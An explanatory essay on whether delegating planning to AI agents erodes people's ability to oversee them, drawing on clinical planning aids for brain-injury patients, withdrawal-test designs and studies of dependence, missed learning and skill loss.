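# Does delegating planning to AI agents erode the judgement needed to oversee them?

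## Planning, the aids that support it, and the argument for erosion

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction, and people have begun to use agents for ordinary errands such as planning a holiday. A traveller enters a destination, a budget and a few preferences, and the agent returns a plan with flights, a hotel and activities for each of seven days. The traveller reads and approves the plan, and the agent makes the bookings. Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that Lola can already book trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

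Approving the plan is the traveller's chance to catch mistakes, such as a flight that lands after the last train has left or a visit to an aunt on a day when she works. Oversight means following what an agent plans and does closely enough to notice such errors and stop or correct them. The catch rate is the share of errors that the overseer notices. Someone who has planned a dozen trips by hand probably knows where such plans go wrong. It is less clear whether that person still knows after three years of pressing "approve", or whether someone who has never planned a trip will ever learn. The same uncertainty applies to people who let agents plan software or research.

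Those plans can now be long. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, finished an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Both figures had risen since March, from 23% and 13%, but staff had also changed which tasks they gave the agents, which may explain part of the rise. The hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the same distinction for its own measure of task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An overseer may therefore receive half a day's worth of decisions at once,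 from a system that still fails to finish more than half of such tasks without help.

### What an agent takes over

Planning has at least five parts: forming a goal, ordering the steps towards it, remembering the intention until it is time to act, starting on time, and checking progress.

Agents take over the ordering of steps more completely than any other part of planning. In the travel case, the agent works out which city comes first and how much fits into a day. It also takes over remembering and starting if it makes the bookings itself; otherwise, these stay with the user. *Agoda launches AI trip planner canvas in mobile app* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a planner that lays out flights, accommodation and activities day by day, with the travel times between them. The user completes the bookings, and so can still forget to buy a ticket.

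The user still nominally sets the goal. But a request for "a week somewhere warm for under £1,500" doesn't specify beach or city, early starts or late ones, so the agent chooses. A user who accepts those choices without much thought has let the agent set part of the goal. In professional work, people seem to keep more control over goals. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). One reason may be that models are weaker at this kind of work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

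The user and the agent share the checking. An agent can confirm that a payment went through, but the user has to judge whether the whole week is the one they wanted. So the user still sets the goal and does the final check, but hands over most of the steps in between. The worry about erosion is that people may learn how to do the final check by doing those steps themselves.

### Executive function, prospective memory and goal neglect

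Psychologists use the term "executive function" for the mental processes that set goals, order steps, start actions, switch between tasks and check progress. Researchers associate it particularly with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Prospective memory is the narrower ability to remember to carry out an intended action at the right later moment, such as taking a pill at nine. Lapses are common in healthy people. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, cite diary studies in which forgotten intentions made up 50–70% of everyday memory failures, far more than forgotten names and facts.

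In 1996, Duncan and colleagues described goal neglect, in which a person understands and remembers a goal but still does not act on it. One example is a patient known as R.P., who had a brain haemorrhage at 42 that damaged both frontal lobes. *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits* (Fish, Manly and Wilson, 2007) reports that her general intelligence, naming and memory were all in the average range when she was assessed at about 60. Yet although she knew what she had to do and wanted to do it, she took about five hours to get ready in the morning, drifted between chores without finishing them, and missed her medication unless her husband prompted her.

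The Hotel Test, one of the tests Fish and colleagues gave R.P., isolates the problem rather well. It sets five simple tasks, such as sorting coins, and allows fifteen minutes in total. Each task would take longer than that to finish, so the sensible approach is to spend three minutes on each. People without brain injury almost always attempt all five. R.P. attempted only two, although she could state the aim correctly before and after the test and the tester reminded her of it halfway through. On a separate test of prospective memory, she remembered what she was supposed to do but failed to start doing it.

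R.P.'s case shows that the parts of planning can fail separately. A person can pass every test of knowing a plan and still be unable to carry it out. The reverse may also hold, so a person who has stopped making plans might keep the knowledge needed to judge them. R.P.'s case doesn't settle whether this is true of people who delegate planning to AI agents, but it is a reason to doubt any argument that treats planning as a single ability that a person either has or lacks.

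Intentions also differ in how tightly they are bound to a time. Fish and colleagues cite Ellis, who in 1988 distinguished intentions with a set moment ("pulses", such as watching a programme at 8 p.m.) from those with a wide window ("steps", such as phoning the bank some time today). Healthy people in Ellis's research often wrote pulses in a diary but rarely wrote down steps, apparently because an intention with no fixed time has no obvious cue to attach it to. An agent doesn't need such a cue, since it can contact the bank whenever it reaches that item on its list. If this is right, agents take on a part of planning that diaries and alarms mostly left to people.

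Writing an appointment in a diary is an example of cognitive offloading, using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. It works very well while the aid is there. Gilbert and colleagues describe a laboratory task in which participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for a few that they must drag to a different side. Relying on memory, people typically get 50–60% of the exceptions right. If they set reminders by moving these circles next to their destinations in advance, they get 90–100%. This improvement is enough to explain why people like reminders, without assuming that their abilities have declined.

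### Planning aids in the clinic

A planning aid is any device or service that takes over part of forming, remembering, starting or checking a plan. Rehabilitation clinics have given such aids to people with brain injuries for decades, including checklists, watch alarms, electronic organisers, phones, and pagers such as NeuroPage, for which office staff set up the reminders and keep the system running. This is the longest-studied case of people handing over planning, and clinicians have recorded what people did before, during and after their use of an aid. Almost no comparable records exist for users of AI agents, because the agents are so new. The comparison is imperfect because an agent also decides the order of the day's tasks, while R.P., one of the pager users, drew up her schedule of messages with her husband and relied on the pager only for remembering and starting. Most of these patients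 had also lost some ability before they received the aid, unlike a healthy traveller who uses an agent.

### The argument for erosion

The case that delegation erodes judgement needs four premises:

1. A planning agent replaces the user's own practice at planning.
2. Ability that people do not practise declines, or never forms.
3. Someone who cannot plan a task cannot catch errors in a plan for it.
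4. Nothing else in the arrangement makes up for the loss.

If all four premises hold, people who delegate planning to agents become worse at overseeing them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) hold this conclusion in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation (the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in). The doubters they answer reject different premises. Some deny that ability declines much, because they expect the mental effects to be modest and to fade as people adapt. Others expect better tools and better-aligned AI to cover the gap, so they can accept the decline and deny that it matters.

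Whether an agent replaces practice depends on what the user would have done otherwise. A traveller who always bought package tours loses no practice by switching to an agent, and one who rewrites half of every plan the agent proposes may get quite a lot. Direct evidence would come from records of how people spend their time before and after they adopt an agent. Experiments on offloading give indirect evidence of how readily people hand work over. In a version of the circle task that Gilbert and colleagues describe, participants choose between relying on memory for full points and using reminders for fewer. At 10 points an item, someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders would average 5.5 points from memory, and so should refuse reminders worth 5 points but accept them at 6. Across several studies, people took the reminders more often than they should have by this calculation.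 In one experiment their choices followed their beliefs about their own memory, even though those beliefs were unrelated to how well they remembered (a correlation of −0.01). People who misjudge their own ability like this will probably hand over more planning than they need to. This supports the premise only modestly, because the task involves intentions that last a few seconds.

To measure decline, researchers have to use withdrawal tests, in which they take the aid away and measure what people can do without it. The clinical trials provide relevant evidence, as do experiments with students, doctors, pilots and programmers. A poor score without the aid proves little by itself, since the person may have scored just as badly before using it. A useful test therefore also needs a measurement from before people used the aid, and preferably a comparison group that kept practising without one.

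The clinical work helps least with the link between making plans and catching errors in them. The trials measured whether patients followed the pager's messages, and hardly ever whether they would have noticed a wrong one. More useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in a plan, or in other automated work, and compare the catch rates of people with more and less skill at the task. The premise is also too strong as worded. A traveller who could never put together an itinerary can still see that two hotel bookings cover the same night. It is more defensible to say that poor planners catch fewer errors, perhaps far fewer of the subtle ones, which makes the conclusion a matter of degree.

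The remaining premise is that nothing makes up for the loss, and people who argue about deskilling tend to pass over it quickly. The number of errors that get through is the number the agent makes multiplied by the share the user misses. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in a hundred plans and a practised user catches 80% of them, so two get through. If a better agent makes five and a user who is out of practice catches 60%, two still get through. The traveller is no worse off, even though the user's judgement has eroded. To test this premise, researchers have to compare whole arrangements, including second reviewers, automatic checks and spells of unaided practice, and count the errors that survive. The calculation above treats all errors alike, which overstates the benefit of the better agent. If improvement removes the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be those that only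 a practised planner would spot, and the catch rate will fall even for users whose skills have not changed.

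## How to tell dependence, missed learning and lost skill apart

Suppose a traveller has let an agent plan every trip for three years, then loses access to it and plans her next holiday badly. Her failure could reflect dependence, missed learning or lost skill.

Dependence means a person performs well with an aid and worse without it, whatever she could do before she had it. Missed learning means she ends up less able than someone who practised without the aid, though no less able than she was at the start. Lost skill means her unaided ability falls below what it was before she had the aid. Dependence can occur with or without either of the other two. Only lost skill is erosion in the strict sense, but missed learning may matter as much for oversight, since a novice who never gets good at planning could be as poor a checker as an expert who has forgotten how.

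### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A woman completes 45 of 100 planned tasks before she has any aid, and 75 of 100 with one. She then attempts another 100 tasks of the same difficulty without the aid. For comparison, a second person also starts at 45, practises unaided over the same period and reaches 55.

| Her score after removal | Against her aided level (75) | Against her own baseline (45) | Against the practised comparison (55) | Verdict |
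|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 lower | 15 higher | 5 higher | Some dependence, no missed learning or skill loss |
| 45 | 30 lower | Equal | 10 lower | Dependence and missed learning |
| 30 | 45 lower | 15 lower | 25 lower | Dependence and skill loss |

Her score drops in every row, which shows only that she depends on the aid. At 60, she does better without help than she did before, perhaps because she learned a routine from the aid. At 45, she looks unharmed compared with her baseline alone, but the comparison person's score shows that she could probably have reached 55. A score of 50 would also count as missed learning, even though she had improved. At 30, she can no longer do 15 tasks that she used to manage, and she has missed out on the 10 that practice would have added.

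Identifying dependence therefore requires her aided level, and identifying skill loss requires her own baseline. Identifying missed learning requires a comparison with someone who practised, plus her baseline to rule out skill loss. The comparison also helps to establish what caused a loss. If the comparison person had slipped from 45 to 32 over the same months, because of illness or because the later tasks were harder than intended, the aid would account for only about 2 of the 15 lost tasks.

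Two such scores can also differ by chance. With 100 independent tasks, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7. The fall from 45 to 30 is a little over twice that, but the gap between 60 and 55 is less than one standard error, so it is almost no evidence of a real difference. Real records usually provide weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because performance is similar from one day to the next. In the diary that R.P.'s husband kept, Fish and colleagues found correlations of around 0.3 between neighbouring data points, so they had to use a statistical model that allowed for this.

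A low score can also mean that someone has stopped trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved problems with AI later solved fewer without it than a control group did, and skipped more. The researchers read the skipping as reduced persistence and motivation, which differs from being unable to do the work. They warn that more people may have dropped out of the control group, which could have inflated the gap between the groups.

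### Three ways to take an aid away

The simplest design follows one person before they use an aid, while they use it and after it is removed. Researchers call this an ABA, reversal or withdrawal design, and they usually repeat it with several people. Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff (2013), in *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions*, describe four teenagers with type 1 diabetes whose doctors wanted them to test their blood glucose four times a day. The teenagers averaged 1.7 tests a day at baseline, 5.7 while they could earn vouchers for testing, and 3.1 after the vouchers stopped. Vouchers are an incentive, not a planning aid, but the same comparisons apply to both. Testing fell when the vouchers stopped, so the teenagers depended on them to some extent, but it stayed above baseline. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether they missed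 any learning.

Clinicians developed this design to find out whether a treatment works, so they want to see its benefit disappear when it stops. If people smoke less during a treatment and more after it, a rise in the price of cigarettes is an unlikely explanation. The design therefore suits treatments whose effects wear off, and Dallery and colleagues say it does not apply to irreversible behaviour. A clean return to baseline is good evidence both that an aid worked and that it taught nothing lasting. Guidelines cited in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* call for at least three chances to see an effect, which a single ABA sequence does not provide. Fish and colleagues tested R.P. over eight phases. She went straight back to baseline when they removed the pager, but her test scores had barely changed in ten years, which looks like dependence without skill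 loss.

A randomised crossover adds a waiting group. Researchers randomly assign people to get the aid at once or to wait for it. After some weeks, the first group returns the aid and the second group receives it. The second group's scores during the wait show how much people improve through natural recovery or because someone is monitoring them. After the switch, the researchers can see whether the first group keeps its gains. This may differ between patients. In *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2007), people with traumatic brain injuries, as a group, kept the benefit of a pager after returning it, but people with strokes did not.

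The weakness of the crossover is that the waiting group receives the aid just when the researchers most need an unaided comparison. They can still look for skill loss by comparing the first group with its own baseline. To measure missed learning properly, they need another group that practises without the aid throughout.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) included a control group that worked without AI. Its 124 participants arranged six objects to satisfy five logical constraints, first alone, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI, then alone again. Every group got faster. Those without hints improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. This is the pattern of missed learning, and without a control group the study would have shown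 only that people improved after using AI. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the gap between no hints and cheap hints is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. The groups also differed only in speed, and were equally accurate at the end.

These designs usually tell people that the aid will be removed, so they can prepare. A third approach withdraws the aid without warning. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) asked students to judge whether strings of letters were words. When certain words appeared, students also had to press the space bar and type a partner word, such as MANOR after DUNE. Some students had on-screen reminders of the pairs in a first session. Before a second session with new pairs, the experimenters promised these students reminders again, then withheld them from half. Students who got the promised reminders responded correctly to 76% of the target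 words, compared with 15% for those who expected reminders but got none and 29% for comparable students who had never had any.

The students who scored 15% had probably not bothered to keep the pairs in mind. Skill loss is hard to believe as an explanation, because the pairs were new and the students had used reminders for only one short session. When the experimenters interrupted the task to ask what students were thinking about, those with a firm promise of reminders mentioned the pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those without reminders. An unannounced failure therefore measures people's readiness to take over as well as their ability. Warnings may not fix this easily, since students who were told that reminders had only a 50% chance of appearing, and then got none, still scored just 21%.

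### Restoring an ability or compensating for it

Rehabilitation specialists distinguish between restoration, which aims to bring a patient's own memory or planning back towards its level before the injury, and compensation, which leaves the ability as it is and gives the patient another way to get things done, such as a diary or a pager.

The evidence for restoration through repeated exercises is poor. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) describes a study by Berg and colleagues in which patients with memory problems either learned memory strategies, practised memory tasks and games, or had no training. The patients who practised said their memory had improved, but their test scores did not change significantly and stayed close to those of the untrained group. Computer-based training has produced better test results, but Gopi and colleagues found limited evidence that the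 gains carry over to daily life.

For many patients, then, the comparison person in the invented example would stay at about 45 despite practising hard, rather than rise to 55. A patient in that position misses no learning by using an aid. If she had to manage alone, she would complete 30 fewer tasks in every hundred, some of which might be doses of medicine. Permanent compensation is the right choice for her, and depending on the aid counts as success. R.P. was still using her pager six months after the study, and her husband reported that the couple had more free time and could accept invitations in the morning.

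Choosing to rely on an aid means that somebody has to keep it going. Years earlier, R.P. had exchanged her first pager for an organiser that she had to programme herself. She used it less and less, and the old problems returned. The choice is also different for a healthy person whose planning would improve with practice. Such a person may still reasonably decide not to learn, as long as nobody is relying on them to check the agent's plans.

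### The missing measurement

Most studies that withdraw the AI don't measure the catch rate, which is the share of flawed plans that people reject, and a person's unaided score cannot replace it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the simulated AI was always right, so participants had no errors to catch. Researchers who plant errors have to do so while people still have the AI. They should also count the sound plans that people reject, because someone who rejects every plan has a catch rate of 100%.

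A user catches an error only if she examines the faulty step and recognises what is wrong with it, so her catch rate is roughly the product of those two chances. Suppose the woman in the invented example examines 90% of an agent's steps and recognises 80% of the errors in them, which gives a catch rate of 72%. If she grows less careful after months of good plans and examines only half the steps, her catch rate falls to 40%. Her ability to recognise errors has not changed, and she might still complete 45 tasks in a withdrawal test. Conversely, her unaided score could fall to 30 while her catch rate held steady, if the agent began to mark its least certain steps and she checked those more thoroughly.

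There is some evidence that people with intact skills miss errors in this way. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes cases in which wrong advice from a system displaces a clinician's correct judgement, so the clinician had the skill to get the answer. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) discusses an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that included a management problem chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. People using AI were 19% less likely to solve it than people working alone, although nothing in the experiment suggested that they had lost professional knowledge.

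Planting errors in an AI's work is a better test of how well people check it than asking them. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people caught fewer AI errors as they relied on AI more, while their confidence did not fall.

### "Deskilling" and "never-skilling"

Medical writers have terms for some of these outcomes. Greengrass uses "deskilling" for losing a capability that a clinician already has, "never-skilling" for failing to develop it, and "mis-skilling" for absorbing an AI's errors into later reasoning. Tsim and colleagues call the three a "triad of skill failure".

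Deskilling in this sense is the same as skill loss. Never-skilling is the most severe form of missed learning, where a trainee does not become competent at all. Someone who reaches 50 when practice would have taken her to 55 has missed some learning, but it would be odd to call her never-skilled. The triad has no term for dependence. Mis-skilling would not show up in the invented example, because a total of 45 completed tasks does not show what went wrong with the other 55. Researchers would have to check whether people's unaided mistakes resemble the AI's. Mis-skilling could be the worst outcome for oversight, since a person who has learned an agent's mistakes will tend to approve them.

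Writers do not use "deskilling" consistently. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compares people's unaided performance with that of a control group that had no AI, which tests for missed learning. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* quotes a definition in which clinicians have "reduced opportunities to exercise particular skills". This is a loss of practice, which may or may not lead to a loss of ability. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with an older meaning, that a task comes to require less skill, which can happen without anyone getting worse at it. It then turns to the erosion of clinical reasoning. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses a separate term, "upskilling inhibition", for reduced opportunities to acquire skills.

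A claim of deskilling depends on a sound comparison. In the best-known study, experienced doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced. This study is about lost skill, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

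## Devices that plan for people and cues that prompt people to plan

The argument that delegation erodes judgement assumes that a planning agent replaces its user's own practice at planning. Comparing clinical aids is one way to test this, because they vary widely in how much planning they take over. At one end of the range, a pocket computer plans a patient's day and revises the plan when she runs late. At the other, a text message reading "STOP" prompts the patient to recall what she meant to do and decide what comes next. If delegation reduces practice, the pocket computer should reduce it far more than the text message does.

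Researchers often classify these aids by function. The classes in *Recent Advances in Microprompting Technology* include reminding, navigating and micro-prompting, which means guiding someone through a task one small step at a time. For questions about practice, it is more useful to classify aids by which stages of an intention the patient still handles herself. *The efficacy of prospective memory rehabilitation plus metacognitive skills training for adults* (Fleming, Ownsworth and colleagues, 2017) lists five stages, following Ellis: forming the intention, holding it while busy with something else, reaching the time to act, starting and carrying out the action, and evaluating the result. An ordinary alarm only marks the time to act, but other aids help with most of the stages.

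### PEAT and the schedule that revises itself

The Planning and Execution Assistant and Trainer, or PEAT, goes furthest in planning for its users. Its developer, Levinson, founded Attention Control Systems in California in 1996 to sell it to people with memory, attention and cognitive disorders. NASA, whose planning research went into the device, describes it as a pocket-sized computer with a calendar, an address book and a built-in phone. PEAT cues users to start and stop activities, monitors their progress, and adjusts the schedule after a delay or a change to the calendar.

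In its slides, the company (ACS, 2006) lists "floating tasks", which have no fixed hour, among PEAT's features. For example, a user might have a doctor's appointment at eleven and want to go shopping at some point that day. If breakfast runs forty minutes over and the shopping trip no longer fits before the appointment, an ordinary alarm for the trip still rings at the old time, whereas PEAT can move the trip to the afternoon. Floating tasks are much like the intentions Ellis called "steps", which healthy people rarely wrote in their diaries, so PEAT took on this part of planning well before AI agents did.

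PEAT detects the overrun from the Start and Stop buttons the user presses. Its screen then shows a "Cue Card" for only the current activity. That is probably a relief to someone who loses track easily. But a user who follows the cards has little reason to look at the whole day or ask why the shopping moved, so she gets hardly any practice at putting tasks in order and few chances to spot a bad schedule.

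Martha Pollack, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took a similar approach with Autominder, a system for older people. It models a person's daily plans, tracks how the person carries them out, and picks a suitable moment for each reminder. Pollack contrasted it with existing aids, which mainly sounded alarms at preset times.

PEAT is the closest clinical precedent for an AI agent, and the US Department of Education funded clinical research on it. The accounts by NASA and ACS explain how the device works, but they are not evidence for or against erosion. Only testing users after the device is taken away could show what happens to their own planning.

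### Prompting one step at a time

COACH guides people with dementia through a single task, handwashing. *Automated prompting technologies in rehabilitation and at home* (O'Neill, Best and colleagues, 2013) explains that a camera tracks the position of the user's hands, so the system can detect how far the wash has got and select the right audio prompt. The order of the steps hardly varies, so COACH does no planning in PEAT's sense. It takes over remembering what comes next and noticing slips.

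Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, alternated two periods without the device and two with it. They reported how many of five handwashing steps each of six people completed independently. One participant scored 20 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test on which lower scores mean greater impairment. With the device, this person's independent steps rose from 3.60 to 4.53, and the average number of interactions with a carer fell from 4.10 to 1.33. A participant who scored only 4 on the test improved from 0.38 steps to 1.33, but needed about 15 interactions both with and without the device. Another participant already completed 4.95 steps without the device and had almost no room to improve.

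These averages combine the two periods without COACH, so they can't show whether people washed better or worse after using it than before. Separate figures would also need careful interpretation, because dementia gets worse with time and that alone might make the later period look worse.

Mihailidis and colleagues graded the device as well as the people. They counted a prompt after a mistake as a hit, silence after a mistake as a miss, and a prompt to someone who had made no mistake as a false alarm. Each false alarm is a device error that the user could catch by ignoring the prompt. Researchers could approximate a catch rate for such a device by recording how often people obeyed its false alarms.

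GUIDE talks people with brain injuries through everyday routines, imitating the prompts a carer would give. Someone first maps the routine as small steps, along with the problems that commonly come up. The software then asks yes-or-no questions about each step. A yes leads to the next question or step, and a no starts a sub-routine for solving the problem. If a patient answers that his clothes are not ready, for instance, GUIDE might suggest where to look. More able patients therefore get through quickly, while others get more help.

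O'Neill and colleagues tried GUIDE with Mr M, a 61-year-old retired electrician who had severe memory and executive impairments after a brain haemorrhage. He would leave out parts of his morning routine and then tell staff he had done them. Over 28 recorded mornings without GUIDE, he averaged 1.04 errors and completed the routine without a prompt from staff only once. Over 12 mornings with it, he made no errors and needed no staff prompts on six. The researchers also compared each GUIDE morning with each morning without it. The GUIDE morning had the better rating in about 75% of the 336 pairs, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no effect.

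Somebody then switched GUIDE off by accident, and it stayed off for four days. Mr M's performance dipped, and his ratings rose to an average of 4.94 out of 5 once GUIDE was running again. Only three of the mornings without it produced data, which is enough to suggest some dependence but far too few to tell whether he fell back to his starting level or below it.

In his first days at home without GUIDE, he averaged 1.67 errors, compared with 1.04 on the ward before he had ever used it. With only one patient, we can't tell whether this increase reflects skill loss, chance or the change of setting. The home average comes from six observations that varied a great deal, and if the days were independent, the difference of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.75. His sister had also replaced the staff as the observer, and he could make new mistakes at home, such as forgetting his phone or dressing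 for the wrong weather. GUIDE helped less there too, since he still averaged 1.36 errors with it.

The randomised trial of GUIDE involved 24 inpatients with brain injuries, two thirds of them traumatic. O'Neill, Best and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of a Micro-Prompting Technology in Reducing Support Needed by People*, found that patients needed significantly less support from staff with GUIDE than in usual rehabilitation. In a summary for the Scottish government office that funded the project, Best, Gillespie and colleagues reported that patients made significantly fewer errors in the morning routine, but that the fall in the number of prompts was not statistically significant. Both accounts favour GUIDE, but they differ on which result was statistically significant, which suggests that the effects were close to the limit of what such a small trial can detect.

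The trial also included a return-to-baseline phase, but its abstract gives no results for that phase. According to the funder's summary, Best and colleagues reported that patients tended to make fewer errors on an unfamiliar laundry task after the intervention. If this tendency is real, patients retained something they had learned from a device that prompted every step. They probably learned the sequence for doing laundry rather than how to plan, so they might still be stuck if the detergent ran out.

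Neither COACH nor GUIDE fits the premise about lost practice very well. Mr M joined the study because he could follow his routine when staff prompted him but left out steps when they didn't, so GUIDE mostly replaced a support worker's prompts. COACH likewise did work that a carer would otherwise have done. A device can control every step of a task yet displace little of the user's own planning if someone else was already supplying the plan. GUIDE's questions may even have given Mr M some extra practice at checking, since he had to answer one before he could move on.

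### Tones in the Hotel Test

A content-free cue prompts people to stop and review their goals without specifying what to do. The patient still has to form the plan, choose the next step and judge the result. Researchers first tried such cues in short laboratory tasks, mainly the Hotel Test, on which R.P. attempted only two of the five tasks.

In the Hotel Test, people imagine that they work in a hotel and want a feel for the job. *The Hotel Test of multitasking* (Milia-Argeiti, 2022) lists the five tasks: preparing bills, sorting coins given to charity, finding phone numbers, putting name tags in order and checking a leaflet for mistakes. People must also press a button to open and close the garage doors at two set times.

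One score is the number of tasks attempted, and another is the total deviation from the ideal of three minutes per task. Someone who spends all 15 minutes on the coins goes 12 minutes over on that task and falls 3 minutes short on each of the other four, for a total of 24 minutes. Someone who splits the time evenly between two tasks has a deviation of 18 minutes. The second score is useful because a person could attempt all five tasks and still spend nearly the whole session on one.

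Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of executive function*, gave the test to ten patients with brain injuries, with and without interrupting tones. The tones came at random intervals, so patients could not use them as a three-minute timer. Without tones, the patients did significantly worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ, often because they carried on with one task at the expense of the others. With tones, their scores improved significantly and no longer differed significantly from the healthy group's on important measures. With only ten patients, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they had caught up. The improvement is more informative because the tones contained no information about bills or name tags. The patients must already have known what to do but needed an interruption to make them think of it.

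In an earlier experiment, Jessica Fish, who also led the later study of R.P., and her colleagues tested whether this could work outside a laboratory, over days instead of minutes. Gracey, Fish and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM)*. Twenty people with brain injuries learned to link the word "STOP" with pausing and reviewing their intentions. They had to phone a voicemail service at four set times each day for ten days. On five of those days, chosen at random, they received eight texts reading "STOP!", none within an hour of a call. They made more calls on those days, and made them closer to the right time.

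The texts came too early or too late to remind people when the call was due, so they must have helped by prompting people to review what they had planned. Each day without texts was also a very short withdrawal test, and people did worse on those days. The effect seems to have depended on a recent cue, even though people had learned the strategy and could have used it every day.

Even a cue without content relieves people of having to notice when to stop and think. Gracey and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which periodic alerts did not improve performance on a test of sustained attention, but did reduce activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex. The study's researchers concluded that the alerts had reduced people's reliance on their own control of attention. This is a fairly speculative reading of a brain scan. If it is right, a patient who receives "STOP" texts practises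 reviewing her plans but gets less practice at remembering to do so.

### Three weeks of "STOP" texts

The AIM trial tested these texts on people's own daily intentions, in combination with goal management training, a course in setting goals, breaking them into steps, resisting distractions and monitoring progress. In *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke*, Zemsky and Gillen (2025) include the training among current strategies and describe a "Stop-Relax-Refocus" routine for people who notice they are distracted.

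A full course usually includes at least 14 hours of teaching. Gracey and colleagues cut it to two sessions of 90 to 120 minutes each. Participants discussed everyday slips, such as walking into a room and forgetting why, and practised picturing their steps on a "mental blackboard". In one exercise, they broke the planning of a trip away into manageable steps, the same work that a traveller hands to an AI agent. They also learned the acronym STOP, for "Stop, Think, Organise, Plan". After the training, they received eight "STOP" texts each working day, at random times between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.

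The researchers recorded a three-week baseline and randomly assigned 74 people with brain injuries to two groups. One group received the AIM training and texts for three weeks. The other had sessions of the same length, in which they learned about brain injury and played *Tetris*, and received eight texts a day asking them to ignore the message. The second group then received AIM while the first received nothing, which let the researchers see what happened when the texts stopped.

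The 59 people who completed the trial achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their intentions with AIM than without it (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4). At that rate, someone with ten intentions a day would complete one extra about every three days. When the researchers compared everyone by original group at the end of the first phase, including people who later dropped out, the AIM group had achieved 64% of its intentions and the other group 63% (P = 0.87). This comparison had little chance of detecting a modest effect, and its confidence interval ran from 9 points worse with AIM to 11 points better. It makes the 3.7-point gain look less reliable, but it doesn't show that AIM was useless.

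The timing of the 3.7-point benefit helps reconcile the two results. Among people who completed the trial, the groups were only 1.4 points apart at the end of the first phase. Much of the overall benefit therefore probably came from the second phase, when one group began to receive "STOP" texts and the other group's texts stopped. In a crossover analysis, a fall after the texts stop counts in AIM's favour, as does a rise after they start, so part of the reported benefit may be a withdrawal effect.

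Gracey and colleagues concluded that any benefit of the training was detectable only while people were receiving the texts. They noted that more time had also passed since the training by the time the texts stopped, which could explain some of the change. Participants took the Hotel Test without cues after each phase, and AIM made no difference to their scores. On the definitions used for withdrawal tests, this looks like dependence on the cue without skill loss. The evidence against skill loss is weak, however. Milia-Argeiti reviewed 11 studies of the Hotel Test in people with brain injuries and found that none had measured its reliability, so nobody knows how large a change in ability must be to be distinguishable from ordinary variation. The trial also had no group that practised planning unaided throughout, so it could not test for missed learning, and it had no later follow-up.

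Another difficulty is that participants recorded their own successes in a diary for every task except a phone-call task. Fleming and colleagues cite research in which people with traumatic brain injuries rated themselves as no more forgetful than healthy people, while their relatives reported many more lapses. A diary kept by such a person may miss important failures. The phone-call task avoids this problem because an answerphone recorded the calls, and here the benefit was larger, at 7 points. Performance on this task after the texts stopped may have varied with the type of injury. People who had had strokes seemed to lose more when AIM ended than they had gained from it, while people with traumatic injuries responded more as the researchers had hoped. These groups had only 21 and 27 people, so the difference needs further research before it can be treated as a finding.

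The AIM results count against a simple version of the erosion argument, in which aids that leave the planning to people preserve their ability to plan by keeping them in practice. Participants received up to eight prompts a day to review their own plans, but three weeks of this produced no detectable improvement once the prompts ended. More training might have produced one. Gracey and colleagues cite a trial of group goal management training combined with text reminders, in which participants still did better on neuropsychological tests six months later. That trial did not separate the effects of the training and the texts, but the training seems more likely to have produced such a lasting benefit.

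### Where AI agents fall on the scale

The table orders the aids roughly by how much they take over, from most to least. An agent that both plans and books a trip ranks above all the clinical devices.

| Aid | Who orders the steps | What sets off each action | Who judges progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that plans and books | The agent | The agent acts by itself | The agent, with a final check by the user |
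| PEAT | The device, around fixed appointments | A cue from the device | The device, using the user's button presses |
| COACH | The designers, in advance | An audio prompt | The device, using a camera |
| GUIDE | Whoever maps the routine, in advance | A spoken prompt | The patient, by answering yes or no |
| Reminder pager | The patient or family, in advance | A timed message | The patient |
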